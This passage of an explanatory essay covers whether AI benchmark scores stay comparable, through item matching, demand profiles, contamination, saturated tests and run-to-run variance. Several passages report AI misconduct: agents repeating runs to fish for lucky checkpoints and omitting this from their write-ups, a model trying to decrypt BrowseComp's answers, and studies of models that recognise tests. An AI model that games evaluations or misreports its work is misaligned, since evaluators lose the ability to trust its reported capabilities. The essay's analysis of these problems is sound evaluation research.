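new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr

Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies are distributed among the Flickr candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set is distributed like the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9% with 40 workers and stays above zero for any number of workers.

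To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had about 40 new workers judge each image. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to lead by two points, trailed by more than four. The researchers had screened their workers more strictly, which probably raised both averages, but they also found the bias in Recht and colleagues' data. When they repeated the matching with only five workers per image, the loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if the explanation is correct.

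They then estimated how models would have done on new images whose true selection frequencies matched the originals. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5). The remaining drop could come from differences between workers, tuning to the old images or other differences between the populations. The correction also lowered the slope of the line relating new scores to old ones from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). The better models' larger lead on the new images, which had been a reason to rule out tuning, may therefore have come partly from the matching.

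A team that matches mathematics problems by difficulty can make the same mistake. Suppose the second team drafts 2,000 problems that are on average harder than the originals, has five people attempt each one, and keeps 500 whose solve rates match the first team's. Many of the kept problems will be hard ones that their five solvers happened to do well on, so the new test will be harder than the recorded solve rates suggest. After choosing the 500, the team should have new people attempt both sets and compare the average solve rates, because the new results played no part in the selection.

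### New versions of a school mathematics test

GSM8k, a test for language models that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. A typical problem is to work out how many pages someone writes in a year from the length of his letters and how often he sends them. By 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and researchers suspected that some models had memorised the test.

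Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote new problems with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers in GSM1k and GSM8k were of similar size, since models have more trouble with large numbers.

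Matching on answer size avoids the ImageNet problem because the size is known exactly. But the number of steps was only a rough guide to difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues compared the finished sets in other ways. People shown four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, solvers completed an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 new ones. There were only 14 solvers, and their results varied by about one problem, so this check could have missed a modest difference. Two models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets, though models that old solve few such problems.

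Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped most consistently. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. If GSM1k were much harder, nearly every model should have scored lower, so the uneven pattern is better evidence than the small human trial that the two sets are similarly difficult. The pattern suggests a cause specific to certain models, and contamination is the obvious explanation. Even the affected models had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

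*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8k problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models tended to score lower when only the numbers changed. A template keeps the subject matter and solution steps the same, so they can't explain the drop, but less convenient numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of rewriting covers only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a model could do well on every version of the letter-writing problem and fail on a problem about share prices.

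These results come from models of 2024, and school arithmetic no longer distinguishes the leading models. More recent work has moved from rewriting one test to describing what different tests require, so that evaluators can compare items that were not designed to match.

### Rating items by their demands

The most developed system of this kind is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), described by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026). ADeLe rates each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and attention and scanning (finding the relevant details in a text). Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long the item would take a competent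 person. Ten simple additions in one item have more volume than a single addition but need no more quantitative reasoning. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

A written rubric describes each level from 0, no demand, to 5 and above, with three example items per level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve an item at level 3, and the proportion falls tenfold with each higher level. The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item, and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The check would have been more independent if the raters had not helped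 to devise the scales.

The ratings for all the items in a test form its *demand profile*, which shows how many items fall at each level of each scale. Zhou and colleagues use the profile to judge whether a test measures what its makers claim. A test is *sensitive* to an ability if the demand for it has a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the items span a range of levels. It is *specific* if the mean demand for every ability outside the claim is below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards for everything it claimed to measure. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied enough only in its demand for attention and scanning. The thresholds are a matter of choice. A test of only very hard calculations would fail the sensitivity standard because its demands vary too little.

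The researchers also profile each model on the same scales. For each ability, they plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out items on which some other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science at 4.3. The model answered 62% of the items used for that estimate correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40% without changing the estimate.

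Comparing profiles helps to explain why one model can get very different scores on tests of "reasoning". Zhou and colleagues give the results of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Score | What the profile shows |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 90.5% | Low demands for reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher demands for reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
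| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | The highest demands for reasoning |

The two versions of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, make similar demands apart from reasoning, so the gap of almost 50 points between their scores is mostly due to the level of reasoning each requires. The two middle scores are a better warning to evaluators because they differ by less than three points even though the model lost marks for different reasons.

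### Two tests with one name

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Tests A and B are both called "Mathematical Reasoning" and have 100 items each. Most are short, easy calculations, but Test A also has 30 olympiad problems, while Test B has 30 easy calculations whose numbers are scattered through a long contract. For simplicity, suppose a model solves an item whenever its abilities in mathematics and in finding information in long text both exceed what the item requires.

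| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Items with quantitative demand 2 and scanning demand 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Items with quantitative demand 5 and scanning demand 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Items with quantitative demand 2 and scanning demand 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Mean quantitative demand | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean scanning demand | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Score of a model with both abilities at 3 | 70% | 70% |
| Score once its quantitative ability reaches 5.5 | 100% | 70% |

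A model with both abilities at 3 scores 70% on each test, but if the developer then improves the model's mathematics, only its Test A score changes. An evaluator who saw only the name and the original scores might miss this difference and treat the tests as interchangeable. The difference is predictable from the profiles. Test A is sensitive to quantitative reasoning and requires little scanning. In Test B, the quantitative demand is the same for every item, and the scanning demand is too high to meet the specificity standard.

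### How well the ratings predict success

Profiles are useful for comparing tests only if the demands they record affect whether models succeed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to predict, from an item's ratings alone, whether the model would solve it. They report the results as an AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

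| Items to predict | From demand ratings | From a fine-tuned Llama model that reads the question |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, within one to four percentage points on average. (A summary on the company's website, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This probably refers to the AUROC, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o, and not to the share of correct predictions.)

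The last row of the table matters most to someone with an unfamiliar test, and its results depended on the type of model. The preprint gives an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks but only 0.71 for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Today's leading models developed from that type. The battery also has few items at level 5 or above, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it built the first version. The ability estimate for a model that solves nearly everything in the battery would be based mostly on extrapolation.

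### Whether human descriptions fit a model

Blueprints, step counts and demand levels all describe items as people see them, but different things may be difficult for a model. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, and models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new version. When they gave people the images that were hardest for the models, the people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones. So two sets can be equally hard for people but not for models. An item that is hard for people may also be easy for a model. A question about an obscure statute would have a high knowledge demand because few people could recall it, but a model might answer it easily if the statute appeared often in its training data.

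Zhou and colleagues say they do not assume that people and AI systems share a structure of capabilities. They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks need one and not the other, even if the two go together in people. This answers the objection to their choice of scales, but the levels still depend on how many people could solve an item. Their stronger reply is that the ratings predict which items models get right. If difficulty for people were unrelated to difficulty for models, the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

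The reply works better for comparing very different tests than for comparing two forms of one test. The 20 benchmarks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so even a crude measure of difficulty would help predict success across them. Two forms of one mathematics test differ far less, and ratings in whole levels could easily miss a difference in difficulty that changes the score by four points.

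An evaluator can instead group items by how the model itself responds to them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, averaged over the course of the correct answer, and compare them for each pair of items x and y:

S(x, y) = exp(−(τ/2) · [D(p_x‖p_y) + D(p_y‖p_x)])

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and τ sets the scale. S is close to 1 when the model treats the items alike. The paper checks whether S picks up more than shared vocabulary with a test in which each question has two paraphrases and two decoys that use similar words but have different answers.

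This approach works only when the model's probabilities are available, and it doesn't identify what the items in a group have in common. The groups also differ from model to model, which is awkward for a public benchmark but hardly matters to the two mathematics teams, because they are comparing runs of a single model.

It is still practical to start with the human description, since people have to write the items and explain what the score measures. A second team with new problems could follow the blueprint, then try both sets on a few other models before using the new one. If both sets fit the description but most of the models do much worse on one of them, the description has left out something that affects model performance. Larger numbers would be an obvious possible cause, and the team could test this by rewriting the same problems with smaller numbers.

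## When the same items no longer test the same capability

Even if the two mathematics teams' files match exactly, the 500 questions may not test the same thing in both runs, because what a question tests depends partly on what the model learned in training. A model that saw the question and its answer during training can recall the answer, while another has to work it out. A developer may have adjusted the model to do well on that test, or the model may have become so strong that it fails only the faulty questions. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when tested. Psychologists say a test lacks *measurement invariance* when its items work differently for different groups of people, and the same can happen with an older and a newer model.

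### Answers in the training data

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which includes many tests and their answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 50 of the 500 mathematics questions and solves two-thirds of the other 450. It gets 50 + 300 = 350 right, or 70%. On 500 new questions of the same difficulty, it would score about 67%.

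If a model recalls a share c of the items and solves the others at a rate a, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

which is c(1 − a) higher than it would be without recall. Remembering a tenth of the answers therefore adds seven points for a model that can solve 30% of the items, but only one point for a model that can solve 90%. (This assumes that the remembered items are no easier or harder than the others.)

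Contamination is easy to miss because it doesn't make scores less repeatable. If both mathematics runs used the same parameters, the model had memorized the same material each time, so recall is unlikely to explain the four-point gap. If the developer retrained the model on the questions between runs, the second score should have been higher. It was lower, so any contamination would have made the decline look smaller than it was.

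Harding and Sharadin explain why recalled answers are poor evidence of ability. They imagine Kevin, an expert on Ming vases, who might have seen every vase in a test before and memorised which ones were forgeries. His perfect score would show only that he can recognise those vases. He would be detecting forgeries by coincidence, because recognising a vase happens to give him the right verdict if he has seen it before. They also cite a real case, GPT-4, which had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset for testing whether a system can tell which of two things causes the other.

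Changing a question can reveal this kind of memory if the change also alters the answer. Replacing 360 with 400 changes the number of divisors from 24 to 15, since 400 = 2⁴ × 5² and so has 5 × 3 = 15 divisors. A model that has only memorised "24" as the answer to the question about 360 will probably still answer 24. Replacing 360 with 504 would reveal nothing, since 504 also has 24 divisors.

### When recall is part of the ability

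Good mathematicians remember multiplication tables and the rule for counting divisors. A model that recalls the rule and uses it to count the divisors of 360 has solved the problem. Remembering answers can also amount to an ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised all Ming vases, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit integers could add two-digit integers, though it might be unable to add three-digit ones.

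They also allow for narrower abilities. Kevin could do useful work for an auctioneer who handles only vases he has seen before, even though he can't detect forgeries in general. A model that repeats memorised answers could likewise be adequate for a help desk that receives the same 200 questions every week.

Recall therefore supports a claim if it would work just as well on the other questions the claim covers. A test of drug doses is mainly meant to measure recall, so remembered answers support the claim, provided the model also knows the doses the test leaves out. Competition mathematics is different because competitors face new problems every year. If the first mathematics team treated its questions as a sample of such problems, a remembered answer gives almost no information about whether the model could solve the others.

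Many cases fall in between, since a model may have seen a very similar problem with its solution. Harding and Sharadin concede that it is unclear how much a question must be reworded before we can be sure it no longer tests memory.

### Inventing a method or remembering it

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task that tested invention in some runs and something closer to recall in others. The task comes from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI agents can make discoveries in machine learning. An agent has to invent a method that beats a strong existing baseline at *post-training*, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI gave each of two agents 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and left them to think of ideas, program them and run the experiments.

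Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had published in January 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Common post-training methods give the model only a single number for each attempt, such as 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that doesn't. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal. It doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

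GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Before Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose more recent training data probably included the paper. Epoch AI also tested these newer models, which both showed signs of having memorised the paper's details. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to SDPO | Result |
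|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | The highest score, but did not fully solve the task |
| Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and did not fully solve the task |
| Fable 5 | The paper's text | Did not match the paper's score |

The details don't show that Astra is more inventive than Sol, though the scores alone might suggest it. Astra built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO and searched the starting code for that name, but its write-up never mentioned SDPO. Owen and Bye believe that most of Astra's score came from memory.

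However, the task was still hard for models that had the answer. It had become a test of turning a known idea into working code, which is also part of research. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which Fable 5 read the paper, because it changed only the information the model had, while a comparison between Fable 5 and Astra changes both the information and the model.

The earlier runs did not test pure invention either, because Sol's small gain seems to have come from older methods it already knew. By a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% when Epoch AI compares scores after similar training times.

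Epoch AI can't use SDPO again to test invention in models trained on the paper. It plans to repeat the exercise, but each repeat will require a newer discovery, which may be easier or harder to make than SDPO.

### Tuning to a test

A developer can also fit a model to a test without showing it any answers. Developers try many versions of a model and choose among them partly by their benchmark scores. Suppose ten versions are equally good, but their scores on the 500 questions vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the ten will score about three points above the average. If the developer releases that version, its published score will be about three points too high.

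If the chosen version scored well because of lucky replies in the first run, it will lose its advantage when someone reruns the test. But if it happens to suit these particular questions, it will keep the advantage in every rerun and lose it only on new questions.

Both older agents in InnovationEval took advantage of this kind of luck. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. Epoch AI could discount these gains because it had transcripts of the agents' work, but outsiders seldom know how many versions a company tried before publishing a score.

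Tuning can also produce a real but narrow improvement. If a developer trains a model on thousands of competition problems with whole-number answers, a higher score is good evidence that the model has improved at competition problems, but weaker evidence that it has improved at mathematics in general.

Tuning doesn't always do much damage. In the ImageNet case, it was only one possible cause of the 3.6-point drop that remained after Engstrom and colleagues' correction.

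### When only faulty items separate strong models

Evaluators call a test *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and describes this as the ceiling. Faulty items matter more as a test approaches saturation. Strong models can solve the sound items, so faulty ones make up a growing share of their failures, and the differences between their scores increasingly depend on items that no longer test ability fairly.

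This happened to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 items come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, then writes its own fix. It passes if the fix passes a set of tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate items. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

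The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items. It audited 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited items.

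| Flaw | Share of the 138 items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions |
| The tests check for things outside the description | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

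That makes 82 flawed items, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is rough because some of the flawed items may be extremely difficult rather than impossible, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had this setting. Knowing a program's history is normally part of a programmer's skill, but a programmer working before that version came out could not have known this. The 31 items are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, so passes of this kind could easily be mistaken for progress.

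OpenAI checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every item, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some items. This shows that the models had seen those items, but it doesn't measure how much their scores rose as a result. The two problems also make each other worse, because a test that requires a function name missing from the description gives an advantage to any model that has seen the original repair.

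OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The older benchmark is still somewhat useful for comparing two scaffolds around one model, since the model was trained on the same items in both cases.

Replacing a saturated test makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, revised its index twice within about a week. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added new tests. Fable 5.1 had led GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61, but the changes to the index left the two models tied at 53.

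### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had found AUROCs of up to 0.83 with different records.

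Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, since a model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Counting how often models mention unprompted that they may be in a test gives a lower limit. The forum overview *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in a minority of behavioural audits, but several times as often as earlier models. Models may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

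It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's results. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs of test awareness significantly affected its safety behaviour, though the effects varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model.

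Both of those studies concern safety more than skill. In a test of skill, a model might deliberately do badly or use its knowledge of the test to score higher. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to find and decrypt the benchmark's answers instead of doing the research. A score obtained this way is evidence of a different capability from the one BrowseComp was designed to test.

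Test recognition is unlikely to explain the gap between the two mathematics scores, because a competition problem looks like a test in both runs. It matters more when an evaluator compares an older model with a newer one that is better at recognising tests, or uses a test score to predict behaviour in real use.

### What each check can detect

Evaluators have four main ways to check whether familiar items still test what they used to.

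| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items, which the evaluator keeps private | Contamination or tuning that helps only on the public items | Private items that have leaked |
| Items written after the model's training | Whether the model can succeed without having seen the answer | Similar older items in the training data |
| Altered items | Memorised answers | Memorised solutions that still work after the change |
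| Item audits | Wrong answers in the key and unfair scoring | Contamination of sound items |

A lower score on held-out items suggests contamination or tuning, but those items may simply be harder. Testing several models helps tell these explanations apart, as it did with GSM1k. Keeping items private is difficult because an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Artificial Analysis has nevertheless raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% to discourage memorisation.

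Recent items avoid leaked answers for a while. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses research questions from unpublished work, so no model could have learned the results in training. Such questions are scarce, and the article covers only two cases. An evaluator also needs to know when the model's training data ends. Even a new question may have a partly familiar answer, as Sol's use of older methods shows.

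Altering items takes less work, but the new numbers may be harder to work with, as with GSM-Symbolic. In the divisor question, 400 is about as easy to factorise as 360, but a number with two large prime factors would be much harder. To separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, the team could give both versions to a model whose training ended before anyone published the original.

An audit that covers only the items models fail can miss flaws. OpenAI's audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct repairs. But a test that accepts wrong repairs would usually produce a pass, so its item was less likely to be among the 138 items audited. Also auditing a random sample of passes would help find such items.

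None of these checks shows whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since even a private or newly written exam question still looks like an exam question. To find out, evaluators need to compare the model's behaviour on test items with its behaviour on similar requests from real users.

When a check identifies suspect items, the mathematics teams should remove them from both runs and recalculate the scores. Suppose the model had memorised 50 of the 500 answers and gave them correctly both times. Without those items, the first run has 300 correct answers out of 450 and the second has 280, so the scores become 66.7% and 62.2%. The gap grows from 4.0 to 4.4 points because the memorised answers added the same 50 marks to both runs.

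## Measuring how much scores vary between runs

Even if both mathematics teams had used the same model, the same procedure and sound items, their scores would probably differ a little, because a language model doesn't always give the same reply to the same question. To tell whether the four-point gap needs further explanation, we need to know how much scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. Two runs meet the *reproducibility* criterion if their scores differ by no more than repeated runs of the same test normally do.

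### Three words for doing it again

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, distinguishes three ways of repeating a measurement. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (Antunes and Hill, 2024) gives the definitions. The last column below applies them to the mathematics test.

| Term | Who repeats the work | Setup | In the mathematics test |
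|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same team | The same | The first team runs its own files again |
| Reproducibility | A different team | The same | The second team runs the first team's files |
| Replicability | A different team | Its own | The second team writes its own harness and prompts |

In 2020 the ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability", on the advice of a standards organisation, to match other fields. In a small sample of publications, Antunes and Hill found eight that used the old meanings and four that used the new ones, so a team that says it "reproduced" a benchmark score could be using either meaning.

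The US National Academies define reproducing a result as getting it again from the same data and code, and replicating it as getting a consistent result from a new study with its own data. Antunes and Hill treat the two sets of definitions as equivalent, but they can classify the same study differently. For example, a team that writes its own harness and reuses the 500 questions has an independent setup but no new questions.

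*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) compares more than a dozen sets of definitions for terms such as repeatability, reproducibility and replication by what each definition holds fixed, such as the investigators, code, hardware and data. Repeatability holds the most fixed, because the same people repeat the same experiment under the same conditions. Most authors who define both reproducibility and replication make replication the looser term, but they agree on little else.

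Gundersen also separates three things that people call "the result". In an evaluation run, the *outcome* is the set of replies, the *analysis* is the score and the *interpretation* is the conclusion. The two mathematics runs differ in outcome, since 100 marks changed, and in analysis, since one scored 70% and the other 66%. If only the 65% pass mark matters, they agree in interpretation because both runs pass.

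The ACM's definitions require a repeated measurement to agree "with stated precision". Antunes and Hill object that an ordinary computer program should give identical results down to the last bit, because programmers can't find errors otherwise. A language model seldom meets that standard, so evaluators have to state a precision, which they can only determine by measuring how much scores vary between runs.

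### Why replies vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. It often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds a huge number of products for every token, and the order of addition can change the last digits of the scores.

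A change that small matters only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. But every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and produced different solutions.

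In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the changing order to batching. Providers process many customers' requests together, the size of the batch varies with demand, and the software splits up its sums differently for different sizes. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for any given batch. A customer will still see varying replies because she can't control which batch her request joins. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish their parts of a sum at unpredictable times, because a typical calculation contains no step where the finishing order would matter.

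*Mixture-of-experts* models add another source of variation. They send each token to a few of their many specialised parts, and each part has limited capacity, so the choice of parts can depend on other customers' requests at that moment, according to *DiFR* (2025). Hardware matters too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that spreading a model over four chips instead of two generally made its probabilities less stable, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers removed most of the error.

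Providers could prevent batching from changing results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives a request the same result in any batch but runs about 34% slower on average. Results may still differ if the hardware or software changes.

A score would still depend partly on luck even if every run gave the same result. A model that gives the same 500 replies every time might give different ones after a trivial change to the prompt, and repeating the run would not reveal this. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero with the same scaffold. Temperature zero did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the agents they tested, and it increased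 the variation for some.

### Variation between items and within them

Suppose the model has a probability pᵢ of solving item i in any one run. Items differ in difficulty, so the score depends on which items the test contains. And unless pᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, the mark on item i can change from run to run. For marks of 0 and 1 with an average of μ, the variance per item splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = σ_b² + σ_w²

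σ_b² is the variance of pᵢ between items, and σ_w² is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within an item across repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

With a score of 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose 0.15 of this comes from differences between items and 0.06 from variation between runs on the same item. This would happen, for example, if the model always solved 290 of the 500 items, never solved 90, and solved each of the other 120 half the time.

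Scores from two runs on the same items differ only because of chance on those 120 items. The variance of the difference is 2 × 0.06/500 = 0.00024, which gives a standard deviation of 1.55 percentage points. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the two scores should usually be less than 3.0 points apart.

If the second team draws 500 new items from the same population, the variance between items also contributes to the difference in scores. The variance of the difference becomes 2 × 0.21/500 = 0.00084, the standard deviation is 2.9 points, and the limit rises to 5.7 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least four points about 17% of the time on new items, compared with about 1% of the time on the same items.

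The teams can check the figure of 0.06 by counting the items whose marks changed between runs. An item's mark changes with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so about 2 × 0.06 × 500 = 60 marks should change. In the mathematics runs, 100 did. If the first team had measured the 0.06 by repeating its own run, 100 changes would be far too many to be due to chance, and something else about the second run must have differed. If the 0.06 was only a guess, the changes suggest that the true figure is about 0.10. The limit for the same items would then be 3.9 points, and the gap would barely exceed it. Running the first team's setup again would show which explanation is right.

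### These questions or questions like them

The choice between the two limits depends on whether the team's claim treats the items as fixed or random. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes this distinction with two terms. *Benchmark accuracy*, as NIST's *New Report* summarises it, is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Miller (2024) had already treated questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

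A score's margin of error depends on whether the score is used to estimate benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The first team's 70% has a 95% margin of ±2.1 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.0 points for generalized accuracy. The wider margin assumes that the 500 questions are a random sample. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of all the marks by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

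Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from differences between questions and how much comes from repeated attempts at the same question. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently from one attempt to the next, but their performance differed more from one table question to another. If both tasks were repeated on the same questions, scores on the logic task would therefore vary more.

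### Comparing the runs item by item

When both runs use the same items, an evaluator can compare the two marks for each item. Wang illustrates why this helps with exams. If one candidate scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point difference would be better evidence that the first candidate is stronger.

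The standard error of a paired difference depends on the marks that changed. If P_b is the share of items right only in the first run and P_c the share right only in the second, Kübler and colleagues give the variance per item as

P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²

For the mathematics runs, this is 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.198. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the gap is two standard errors. This agrees with the borderline result from tossing a coin for each changed mark. A team that added the variances of the two scores, ignoring the pairing, would get a standard error of 2.9 points and dismiss the gap as noise.

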